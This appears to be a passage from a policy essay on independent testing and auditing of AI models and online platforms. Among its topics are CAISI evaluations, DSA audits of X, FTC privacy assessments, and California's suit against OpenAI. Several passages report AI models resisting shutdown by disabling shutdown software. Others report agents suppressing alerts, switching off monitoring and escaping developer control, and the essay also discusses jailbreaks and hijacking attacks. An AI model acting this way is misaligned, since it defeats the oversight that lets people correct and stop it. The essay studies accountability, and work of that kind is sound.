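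CAISI also published results that a propagandist would have left out, and these deserve a lot of weight because they come from a rival's government. It found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. It also found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, echoed about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks could take over the model. The model also refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, though it never refused to build working attacks on software when nobody stated a malicious purpose.

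One of CAISI's choices probably makes the Chinese models look worse than some users would find them. CAISI tested the safeguards of American models as companies sell them, including any classifiers, but it ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded files on its own servers. It warns that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results. This is the right test for someone who downloads the model, but it may be unfair to Z.ai as a test of its hosted service.

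UK AISI has since covered some of the same ground with its own cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It then worked with its American counterpart, CAISI, to test Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But in 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, whereas the best comparison models did so in an average of 20.

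Britain is an American ally, so a Chinese tester is a better check on national bias. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 through the service available to all customers, with no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. According to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when warned that a shutdown was coming, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow it. Fangcun tested different behaviour from CAISI, so its results do not confirm CAISI's numbers, but they do show that serious criticism of DeepSeek also comes from China.

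White House intervention has also hurt CAISI's standing. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and in June it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the June order as a pause while officials carried out a new executive order. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July, but Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI no longer published its results on censorship. Even with good staff, a tester is not neutral in the sense used here if its government can decide which results appear.

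Two American politicians have relied on the results anyway, though neither had a reason to doubt unfavorable findings about Chinese models. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised CAISI's work on DeepSeek when he asked the White House to let it keep publishing. Khanna cited the Kimi K3 result in a letter where he also questioned how the government was running CAISI.

There is no good evidence that the Chinese developers changed anything because of CAISI. DeepSeek did not immediately comment on Fangcun's report. Fangcun found V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, but DeepSeek could have made those improvements for its own reasons. It had little cause to worry about losing customers, since downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's first report. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee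 found that American companies were still increasingly adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models.

### Scorecards

Some outsiders grade companies without testing their models. They rely on what companies publish, so a company can get a low mark because it has not disclosed its practices. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google a low mark for undisclosed security practices.

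Shlegeris described this dilemma for assessors without access, and it affects what companies gain by publishing. Suppose a company's security deserves 6 out of 10 but the company has published nothing about it. If the graders give it a zero for publishing nothing, it can gain six points by publishing its evidence. If they guess 5 instead, it can gain only one point, and a company that deserves a 3 would lose two points by publishing. But if the graders give a zero, engineers who know that it is wrong may dismiss the other marks too, even those based on solid evidence.

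A scorecard can avoid much of this by grading disclosure separately and leaving a blank where outsiders don't know what a company does. A count by the research firm SemiAnalysis comes close. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm looked at 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31, only nine of them by launch day. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the companies could have run tests privately. A company can't call this count uninformed, because anyone can check it against what the company has published. It can rightly reply that publishing little doesn't make a model dangerous. The count also doesn't show that Chinese developers are more secretive than American ones, since the firm gave no comparable American figure.

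Another approach is to ask companies directly, as the Future of Life Institute does with a questionnaire for its safety index. This lets companies correct wrong guesses about them. But companies that answer are partly assessing themselves, and the institute still has to guess about those that don't.

### What uninvited researchers risk

Researchers who test a product without permission may break its terms of service. In the United States, they may also face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers. Even if no company ever sues, the risk may deter a graduate student without a lawyer from testing.

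A more ordinary danger is losing an account, because a researcher trying to get instructions for making a poison out of a chatbot looks much like a criminal doing the same. OpenAI switched off its bans for UK AISI's testers, but an uninvited researcher has no such exemption and could be locked out halfway through a study. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films.

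In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and technical "safe harbour" for this kind of research. Developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules about privacy and disclosure, or close their accounts for it. Because criminals could call themselves researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers could let universities or another independent body vouch for people, or hear appeals from those who lose their accounts. Who vouches matters because a developer that approves each researcher itself is again choosing its testers.

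Protecting researchers' account access seems more useful than promising not to sue them. A promise not to sue doesn't help researchers who can no longer log in, and most of those who still can will probably never face a legal threat.

In his later paper on in-house evaluation, Longpre also argued for standard flaw reports and a shared centre to pass them on to developers. The centre would help because a jailbreak that works on one chatbot often works on others, and the researcher who finds it may not know whom to tell at each affected company.

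Developers have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities after seeing a draft. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, but it admitted only approved applicants and made them sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic has run similar bounties with invited participants. Google opened a reward programme for security flaws in its AI products in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks, which it asks people to report through the product's feedback button.

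The bounties give companies useful findings and pay people for work that might otherwise get them banned. But a researcher who accepts the terms is testing with the company's permission, and may lose the right to publish. None of these schemes protects someone who wants to run a critical study without asking first and publish the results.

Developers have less control over tests of models that anyone can download. Once CAISI had GLM-5.2 on its own servers, Z.ai could not cut off its access or replace the model with a repaired version during the test. Developers that release their models this way are therefore more exposed to uninvited tests than companies that keep theirs closed, even when the closed models are more capable.

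### Publicity, reproducibility and the tester's standing

The tester's standing is the weakest explanation for these responses. Buolamwini was a graduate student in 2017, and three large companies changed their products within months of hearing from her. CAISI is a government body, but it got no visible response from DeepSeek. Standing probably matters more to people who can't repeat a test themselves, such as a senator or a small firm choosing a model.

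Reproducibility explains developers' responses better, but not completely. A company that can confirm a flaw has a harder time justifying inaction, but it still needs a reason to act. IBM, Microsoft and Twitter could check the complaint on their own systems, and once Twitter's staff had found the same bias, it would have been hard to deny. Amazon could run the same test too, but it argued about which test was relevant. Anyone with enough computing power can also try a jailbreak on DeepSeek's published models, but no repair can be traced to CAISI's report.

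Publicity can give a developer a reason to act on test results, and this explanation fits the cases best, provided that the people who hear about the flaw can hurt the company. IBM and Microsoft sell to businesses and governments that care about accusations of racism, and Gender Shades named the two companies side by side, so each had reason to avoid being the one that hadn't improved. DeepSeek got at least as much bad publicity, but it came from a government that already called the company an adversary, and DeepSeek's users kept downloading.

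The evidence comes from a handful of cases, and it favors publicized ones, because when a researcher privately reports a flaw and the company quietly fixes it, nobody else hears about it. Some repairs also demanded more of the developer than others. Improving gender classification mostly took more varied photographs, and it made the product more accurate for everyone. Withdrawing a profitable model because an uninvited tester showed it was too dangerous to sell would be a much larger sacrifice, and none of these cases shows whether a developer would make it.

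## What regulators do with the findings

A regulator can fine a company, order changes or go to court, so it can force the company to make sacrifices that an uninvited tester can only ask for. Before using these powers, the regulator has to decide how much weight to give an outside finding.

Suppose a law requires chatbots to refuse requests for help with poisons. A developer sends the regulator a report from a testing firm it hired, which found that the model refused every request. The regulator can accept the report as proof that the developer has complied and close the case. It can use the report as a starting point for its own inquiry, perhaps by asking why the firm tested the model only in English. Or it can set the report aside and run its own test.

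Accepting the report as proof takes the least work, but it relies most on the tester. If the developer commissioned the test, the regulator should give a report of problems more weight than a clean one, as in the invented example of 1,000 models. Some laws nearly do the reverse, because a clean report satisfies the requirement and a bad one has no automatic consequence.

A tip can be useful even if it comes from a biased source. If a regulator follows up ten tips and confirms three, it has wasted staff time on the other seven but has not punished anyone unfairly. A regulator that runs its own tests does not have to rely on anyone else's honesty, but it needs skill, money and access. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models suggest that governments can do this work, though neither body can order a developer to change anything.

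The rules for advanced AI are so recent that the best evidence about all this comes from social media and hiring software.

### X's audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The company picks the auditor, sends the report to the European Commission and a national regulator, and later publishes it. The auditor rates compliance with each legal duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. The Commission decides whether there has been a breach, and a negative opinion does not establish one.

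The Commission ruled on three duties that a paid auditor had already examined at X, formerly Twitter, which allows an unusually direct comparison. FTI Consulting worked on the audit from March to August 2024 and reported its conclusions in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the Act.

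| Duty | FTI's conclusion, 2024 | Commission's conclusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving users through the design of the service (Article 25(1)) | Negative | Breach |
| Keeping a searchable public archive of advertisements (Article 39) | Positive on the archive's contents; positive with comments on the search tool and on removed advertisements | Breach |
| Giving researchers access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Positive | Breach |

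FTI had therefore passed X on two of the three duties. X's failures on researchers' access were obvious. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that X approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of them by May. All of this happened during the year FTI was auditing.

FTI concluded that X's advertisement archive kept the required information, including the content of each advertisement. But the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) reports that the archive held links to advertisements instead of copies, so the content disappeared if the advertiser deleted the post. A researcher at ISC-PIF, a French institute, had collected advertisements that 151 users in France saw, and found only 58% of a random sample in the archive. X also made people wait 200 seconds for any search result, even an empty one. The Commission's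 staff bypassed the delay and received results in 15 seconds without errors.

FTI called the archive's output "overly challenging for the average user" but still marked the duty "positive with comments". The Commission quoted the same remark as evidence against X. The auditor and the regulator agreed that the archive was hard to search but disagreed about whether that amounted to a breach.

Even where FTI and the Commission both found a failure, their reasons seem to have differed. In its summary, FTI criticises X for lacking an established procedure to spot manipulative designs. The Commission objected to one design, the blue checkmark. Twitter had given it to accounts whose identity it had confirmed. X sold it to subscribers after a human check that took 53 to 79 seconds on average, by the Commission's calculation.

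FTI had some warning, because the Commission announced preliminary findings against X on all three duties on 12 July 2024, more than six weeks before FTI finished. There is no sign that FTI was trying to please its client, since its fee did not depend on the result and it gave X at least seven negative marks. A likelier explanation is that it looked mainly at whether X had suitable procedures. An auditor who does this can confirm that a company has an application form for researchers but miss that the company rejects almost all applicants. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found the same focus in the first year's audits generally, at least on the duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

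The European Commission used FTI's remark as supporting evidence but did not accept the audit as proof. It had opened proceedings in December 2023, three months before FTI started the audit, and it built the case on its own tests, X's answers to its questions, interviews with experts and independent studies. X cited the auditors' conclusions to defend the archive, but the Commission still found a breach.

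X also complained that the Commission had relied on the French study and passed over more favourable evidence, including a Mozilla Foundation study. The Commission replied that the French study used a different method and a large sample. On this point, the Commission gave the uninvited French study more weight than the audit X had paid for. Fabbri adds that outsiders could in principle reproduce most of the Commission's evidence without confidential information, so it mattered less who had collected it.

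Unlike FTI's recommendations, the decision was binding. It gave X 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

### How X responded to its auditor

FTI also gave X negative marks for how it assessed and reduced risks such as the spread of illegal content. For example, X had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X treated this purely as a safeguard, but FTI thought X should also examine whether the policy created risks.

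X declined to carry out these recommendations. It argued that the Commission was still investigating the same duties and might interpret them differently from FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO. Albert found that, of the 19 services that have published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors that they should often give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating. BDO followed that approach in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025). Of 75 requirements, it gave no opinion on ten that were under investigation, including all three duties in the Commission's later decision. Another 14 were not triggered during the year, so BDO checked only how X planned to meet them. It marked the remaining 51 "positive" or "positive with comments".

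BDO therefore gave no ordinary negative on any duty that FTI had marked negative. It withheld its opinion on three of those duties and passed at least four others, including one on the safety of children. For the duties that BDO passed, the marks alone can't show whether X fixed the problems within the year or BDO applied a more lenient standard.

BDO explained that it could not identify every risk because it lacked the documents behind the Commission's proceedings. This is a reasonable worry for an auditor who might later be sued for contradicting the regulator. But BDO didn't need those documents to search the archive for advertisements that users had seen, as the French researcher had done from outside the company.

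Albert considers this silence a serious failure because it affects the duties where scrutiny matters most. It harms the Commission less than he suggests, since the Commission is already investigating those duties and can run its own tests. The greater harm is to users and other outsiders, because the Commission generally keeps its evidence confidential. Even the X decision became public only because a US House committee released it.

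Some audit laws require companies to change auditors so that the two sides don't grow too close, so a change isn't suspicious in itself. X, however, chose both when to change and whom to hire next. That doesn't prove it was shopping for a favourable auditor, but it shows how easily a company could. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would prevent AI companies from doing so.

Paid auditors in this system do report failures. In the first year, every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion (Gjorgjiev 2026). However, Albert found that only X received one on the duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks. This is largely what evidence from other fields would suggest, since an auditor has more room to favour a client when the standard is vague.

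KPMG (2026), which itself audits platforms under the Act, reports that the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% in the second year, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG calls this a steady improvement. Some platforms probably did improve, but the percentages can also change because an auditor withholds its opinion or a platform hires a different auditor. Both happened across X's two audits.

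### Facebook's privacy assessments

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, has long required companies that mislead people about privacy to hire outside assessors. Its 2012 order against Facebook required an assessment every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid the assessor and chose it with the FTC's approval. The company had to send the FTC the first report, but later ones only when the FTC asked for them.

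Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls. In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. But in December 2015, during that period, Facebook had learned from press reports that an academic had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. In 2018 Facebook estimated that this might have affected up to 87 million people.

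Either PwC did not know about the episode or it did not think the episode changed its conclusion. Both are bad for anyone who had relied on the report, though the first would be partly Facebook's fault.

The design of the assessments probably contributed. The lawyer Megan Gray argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that they were much weaker than the word "audit" suggests, because assessors could rely heavily on what the company told them. For example, if a company promises to review outside apps once a year, an assessor can confirm that the reviews happen without checking whether they would catch an app that sells people's data.

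As early as 2013, however, PwC had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked how some phone makers used the data it shared with them, *The New York Times* reported in November 2018. The published version of PwC's report concealed this finding. The FTC had the full report, but there is no public sign that it followed up before the Cambridge Analytica story broke. Although the assessment was poor proof, it could have given the FTC a useful lead.

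The FTC opened a new investigation in March 2018 only after disclosures by journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which requires the assessor to gather facts and run tests itself rather than rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove an assessor as well as approve one. The FTC evidently thought its earlier power to approve assessors had not been enough.

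These changes resemble the reforms in Gujarat, where auditors became more accurate after outsiders began to check their work. But Facebook still pays the assessor, and the FTC does not assign one at random. No study compares the assessments under the two orders, so we can't say how much they improved.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

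The auditor mainly calculates how often the software selects people from each group. If it selects 50% of men and 42% of women, for example, women have an impact ratio of 0.84. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law doesn't require an employer to stop using software that scores badly. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing the figure and giving notice, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

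*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, tested compliance by having 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to applicants. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

The low numbers don't prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions, and each employer judges whether its own software does that. An employer with no audit may use no such software, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be ignoring it. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

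The same discretion makes the good scores hard to interpret. If an employer's first audit goes badly, its lawyers might advise it to drop the software or to decide that the law never covered it. Dropping biased software would be a success, but deciding that the law doesn't apply would only hide the result. Either way, the public would see mostly good audits.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. They concluded that the law had not created an effective audit system, partly because it left auditors, software vendors and employers to define its central terms. The sample is small, but the conclusion fits the results from the employers' websites.

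The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department responsible for the law, covering the law's first two years. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% went to the wrong place.

The department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, though some might turn out to be lawful. The auditors found more because they looked harder, not because they had new powers or secret evidence.

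A law that relies on complaints is a poor fit for this problem because an applicant rejected by a program usually doesn't know the program exists, let alone that its audit is missing. Anyone can search a company's website, so the department could have used missing audits as leads, but it seldom did.

### The rules for advanced AI

Developers face a similar mix of duties and discretion under the rules for the most capable AI models. The table compares the older systems with the EU's Code of Practice, which applies to those models.

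| Rule | Who picks the outsider | Who pays | Who receives the report | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The Commission and a national regulator, then the public | The platform must act on the recommendations or explain why it won't; the Commission may investigate |
| FTC's 2012 Facebook order | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook | The FTC, automatically only for the first report | Nothing automatic |
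| New York City's hiring law | The employer or the software vendor | The employer or the vendor | The public gets a summary | Nothing automatic |
| EU Code of Practice for AI | The developer | The code names no other payer | The Commission's AI Office, if confidentiality terms allow | The developer weighs it in deciding whether the risk is acceptable; the Commission may act |

**The EU.** NPR differs from Koivula and Tlaie on whether the EU requires outside evaluators because they were describing different documents. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. A developer that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each serious risk, unless one of two exceptions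 applies.

One exception covers a model that is at least as safe as an earlier model with a well-established safety record. The developer has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests of ability. A company launching its most capable model yet will find that difficult, so the exception is likely to mainly benefit developers of smaller or older models.

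The other exception could be much wider. It applies when the developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Only a few dozen testing organisations exist worldwide, so a developer could sometimes fail despite searching in good faith. It could also fail because it offered terms that no careful evaluator would accept, and the AI Office would have to tell these cases apart.

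Outside evaluation is generally required for a signatory's newest and strongest model. But a company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The developer also picks the evaluator, though it has to explain its choice to the AI Office. X did not have to explain its choice when it hired BDO.

The developer sends the AI Office a report on each model, including the outside evaluators' reports where these are available and confidentiality allows. A bad result does not automatically block a release. But under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

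These powers would let the Commission treat an outside report as it treated FTI's audit of X, as one piece of evidence to check against its own. It will need more expertise than it did for X, though, because judging whether a model would help an amateur make a virus is much harder than timing a search with a stopwatch. The contract with the FAR.AI consortium gives the Commission some of that expertise.

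California has taken another approach, giving the state a say in who may act as a verifier. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC reports that Anthropic backed both bills in August and OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act also provides for such organisations. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Fathom, which helped draft the bill, designed the model that inspired these provisions. Under that model, the government would license private groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The model's supporters hope this will keep the groups from depending on the companies' goodwill.

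A licence can exclude incompetent or dishonest verifiers, and the threat of losing it gives the others a reason to be careful. But licensing alone does not determine who picks a company's verifier. If a developer may choose among ten licensed groups and switch every year, it can still do what X did. Both of X's auditors were established firms that would probably have qualified for a licence.

The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is much looser. The one-page document encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Each company picks its own outsider and faces no legal penalty for breaking the promise. The accord may have had some effect, since ITPro noted that OpenAI cited it as one reason for its four agreements with assessors. But that effect is hard to isolate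 because OpenAI had promised closer work with outsiders before it signed.

These AI rules are too new to judge. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models only in August 2026. California's two laws are a few months old, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The accord is equally recent, and a company could satisfy it with a very good assessment or a nearly useless one. The Digital Services Act has had two full rounds of audits, and the records of the FTC and New York City are long enough to show weaknesses that the new rules could repeat.

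### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its agreements with the four assessors, California sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. The lawsuit is a good test of whether a public authority builds its case on outside testers' findings.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state argues this conduct was an unfair business practice and a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers a whole community. It wants the court to order changes, take away any profits from the misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

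The evidence that journalists describe from the complaint comes mainly from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These were reported losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds two OpenAI publications. One disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and the other reported that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

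Neither account lists METR's investigation of the attack, or its later review of OpenAI's monitoring, among the state's evidence. The complaint's figure of about 700 attacking agents may have come from METR, which published the same figure, but it could also have come from OpenAI's own investigation of the attack.

A prosecutor has good reason to prefer the company's own words, because OpenAI can hardly dismiss its own incident reports as the work of a biased or badly informed tester. If the state had relied on METR, OpenAI could have disputed METR's methods, and METR's staff might have had to testify about material they had promised to keep confidential.

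Of the two sides in the suit, only OpenAI has publicly pointed to outside reports. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that publishing "detailed technical and independent reports" was part of an extensive effort to understand the problem. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a challenge every major laboratory had identified. The reports support his claim that OpenAI let outsiders examine the attack, but they are much weaker evidence that its testing was safe before July, the point California disputes.

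Other officials have used the incident as a starting point for investigation. A group of attorneys general demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California subpoenaed the company in October and later sued it. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

The suit could make companies more reluctant to disclose their failures. A developer that sees OpenAI's incident reports quoted in a complaint may write fewer of them, or ask its outside assessors to put less in writing. Brundage and colleagues propose that regulators in some cases receive an auditor's full, unredacted report. That would give officials better evidence than a public summary, but a company that expects them to use the report in court has a stronger reason to limit what the auditor sees.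 A legal duty to report serious incidents would partly solve this, because a company could no longer avoid the risk by keeping quiet.

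## Arrangements meant to make both sides accept a finding

Outside testers' findings are easier to dispute than the company documents California built its case on. People in several fields have tried to make such findings harder to dismiss by agreeing beforehand on who runs the test, who pays for it, or what would count as a bad result. Some of these arrangements have a long track record, but those designed for AI have almost no track record yet.

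### A body that both sides pay for

People can easily dismiss a finding that their opponents paid for. The Health Effects Institute, an American research organisation founded in 1980, tries to avoid this by taking money from both sides of the argument over exhaust fumes. About half of its funding usually comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from 28 companies that make or sell vehicles and engines. Interested parties pay for its work, so it is not strictly neutral, but their interests conflict and an independent board governs the institute.

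In the 1990s, two studies linked early death to fine particles, specks of pollution less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. Harvard's Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The American Cancer Society followed 552,138 adults and found a 17% difference.

In 1997 the EPA used both studies to justify a new limit on fine particles. Critics argued that the researchers had not allowed properly for smoking or lack of exercise, and had measured pollution for too few years. Some insisted that data from federally funded research should be public. But the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, so Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis instead.

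The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes a process that kept the original researchers involved but gave them no control:

- The institute's board appointed nine experts to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had been affiliated with either study, but not everyone who had expressed an opinion on the new limit.
- The experts held a workshop for 75 people, including the original researchers and their critics, to identify the questions worth testing.
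- Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis, and the experts recommended a Canadian one led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. They checked applicants for close ties to the original researchers and for research meant to support one side.
- Everyone signed an agreement on the data. Krewski's team got full access but had to protect the participants' identities and return or dispose of the original records afterwards.
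- The team presented its plan for public comment. The original researchers answered questions and could publish a reply, but they took no part in the analysis.
- A separate panel reviewed the results.

Krewski's team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. It found death rates 28% and 18% higher, close to the published 26% and 17%. It then tried many other statistical models and still found the link between fine particles and death.

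The critics were also partly right. In the Six Cities data, the link became much weaker, though still statistically significant, once the team allowed for the fall in pollution during the study. In the larger study, it weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities or for another pollutant, sulphur dioxide. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. A report written to please either side would probably have left out some of these findings.

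Officials kept using both studies after the reanalysis. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) says the American Cancer Society study played a central role in setting the US limit on particle pollution and in estimating the benefits of cleaner air worldwide. But the EPA had relied on both studies before the reanalysis, so their continued use doesn't show that the reanalysis changed anyone's mind.

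It is harder to tell how many critics the reanalysis persuaded. Suresh Moolgavkar, who had questioned such findings in the 1990s, was still objecting to the statistical models in 2005 and 2007. Well over a decade after the reanalysis, Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, revived the complaint about "secret science", according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. The institute had shown that the numbers were sound, but the public still couldn't see the records and had to trust those who had seen them. An AI assessor who publishes conclusions from confidential evidence will face the same complaint.

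The reanalysis also took more than three years, from Harvard's request in April 1997 to the report in July 2000, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about 15 months. A jointly funded body would therefore suit questions that outlast a single model, such as whether a high score on a virology test predicts that a chatbot can help someone in a laboratory. It would also need developers to hand over their records. Harvard and the American Cancer Society did so voluntarily, though under pressure from the EPA.

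### Opponents who design the test together

Even if nobody objects to the tester, the losing side can say that the test was unfair. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents design the test together and commit themselves before they see the results. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, recommend a procedure based on their own attempt. Its main steps are:

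1. The opponents agree on a first experiment and try to name results that would change their minds, at least to some extent.
2. They state how they would interpret results they don't like. A trusted colleague, the arbiter, records this so that nobody can misremember it later.
3. They accept that the first experiment will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more.
4. The arbiter settles disputes and controls the data. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other.
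5. They publish a joint article, with separate discussions of whatever they still disagree about.

(The method was older than they thought. Mellers and colleagues apologised in an erratum to three researchers who had used a similar one in 1988.)

Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about a question involving Linda, an imaginary philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Asked how many of 100 women like her are bank tellers, people often give a lower number than other people give for bank tellers who are also feminists, even though there cannot be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Kahneman thought people were judging by how well Linda fitted a stereotype. Hertwig thought some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to include anyone who was either. He expected the error to disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman expected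 it to remain.

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. In the first experiment, people estimated an average of 25 bank tellers, but 40 with Hertwig's phrase, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig proposed dropping an extra question about schoolteachers, and the estimates became almost equal, at 21 and 22. Kahneman then proposed adding five questions, and the gap returned, at 14 and 23.

None of them had expected this pattern. Each man admitted that his theory had limits, but they explained the results differently and still disagreed at the end. Two decades later Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* reports that their results favoured Kahneman on the wording.

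A much larger collaboration, the Cogitate consortium, produced no more agreement. Its paper, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), compared two theories of how the brain produces experience. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a network's influence on itself, and its supporters expect to find it mainly in the back of the brain. Workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is thought to play a large part in this.

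Supporters of integrated information theory and workspace theory agreed on the predictions and on what would count as a pass or a fail. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures for up to a second and a half. Integrated information theory predicted that activity in areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the picture disappeared. The researchers found neither the lasting synchrony nor the burst.

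Both sides signed the paper, but neither gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory conceded that the prediction had failed but wrote that the results confirmed their overall claim about the back of the brain. Supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. The neutral researchers declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

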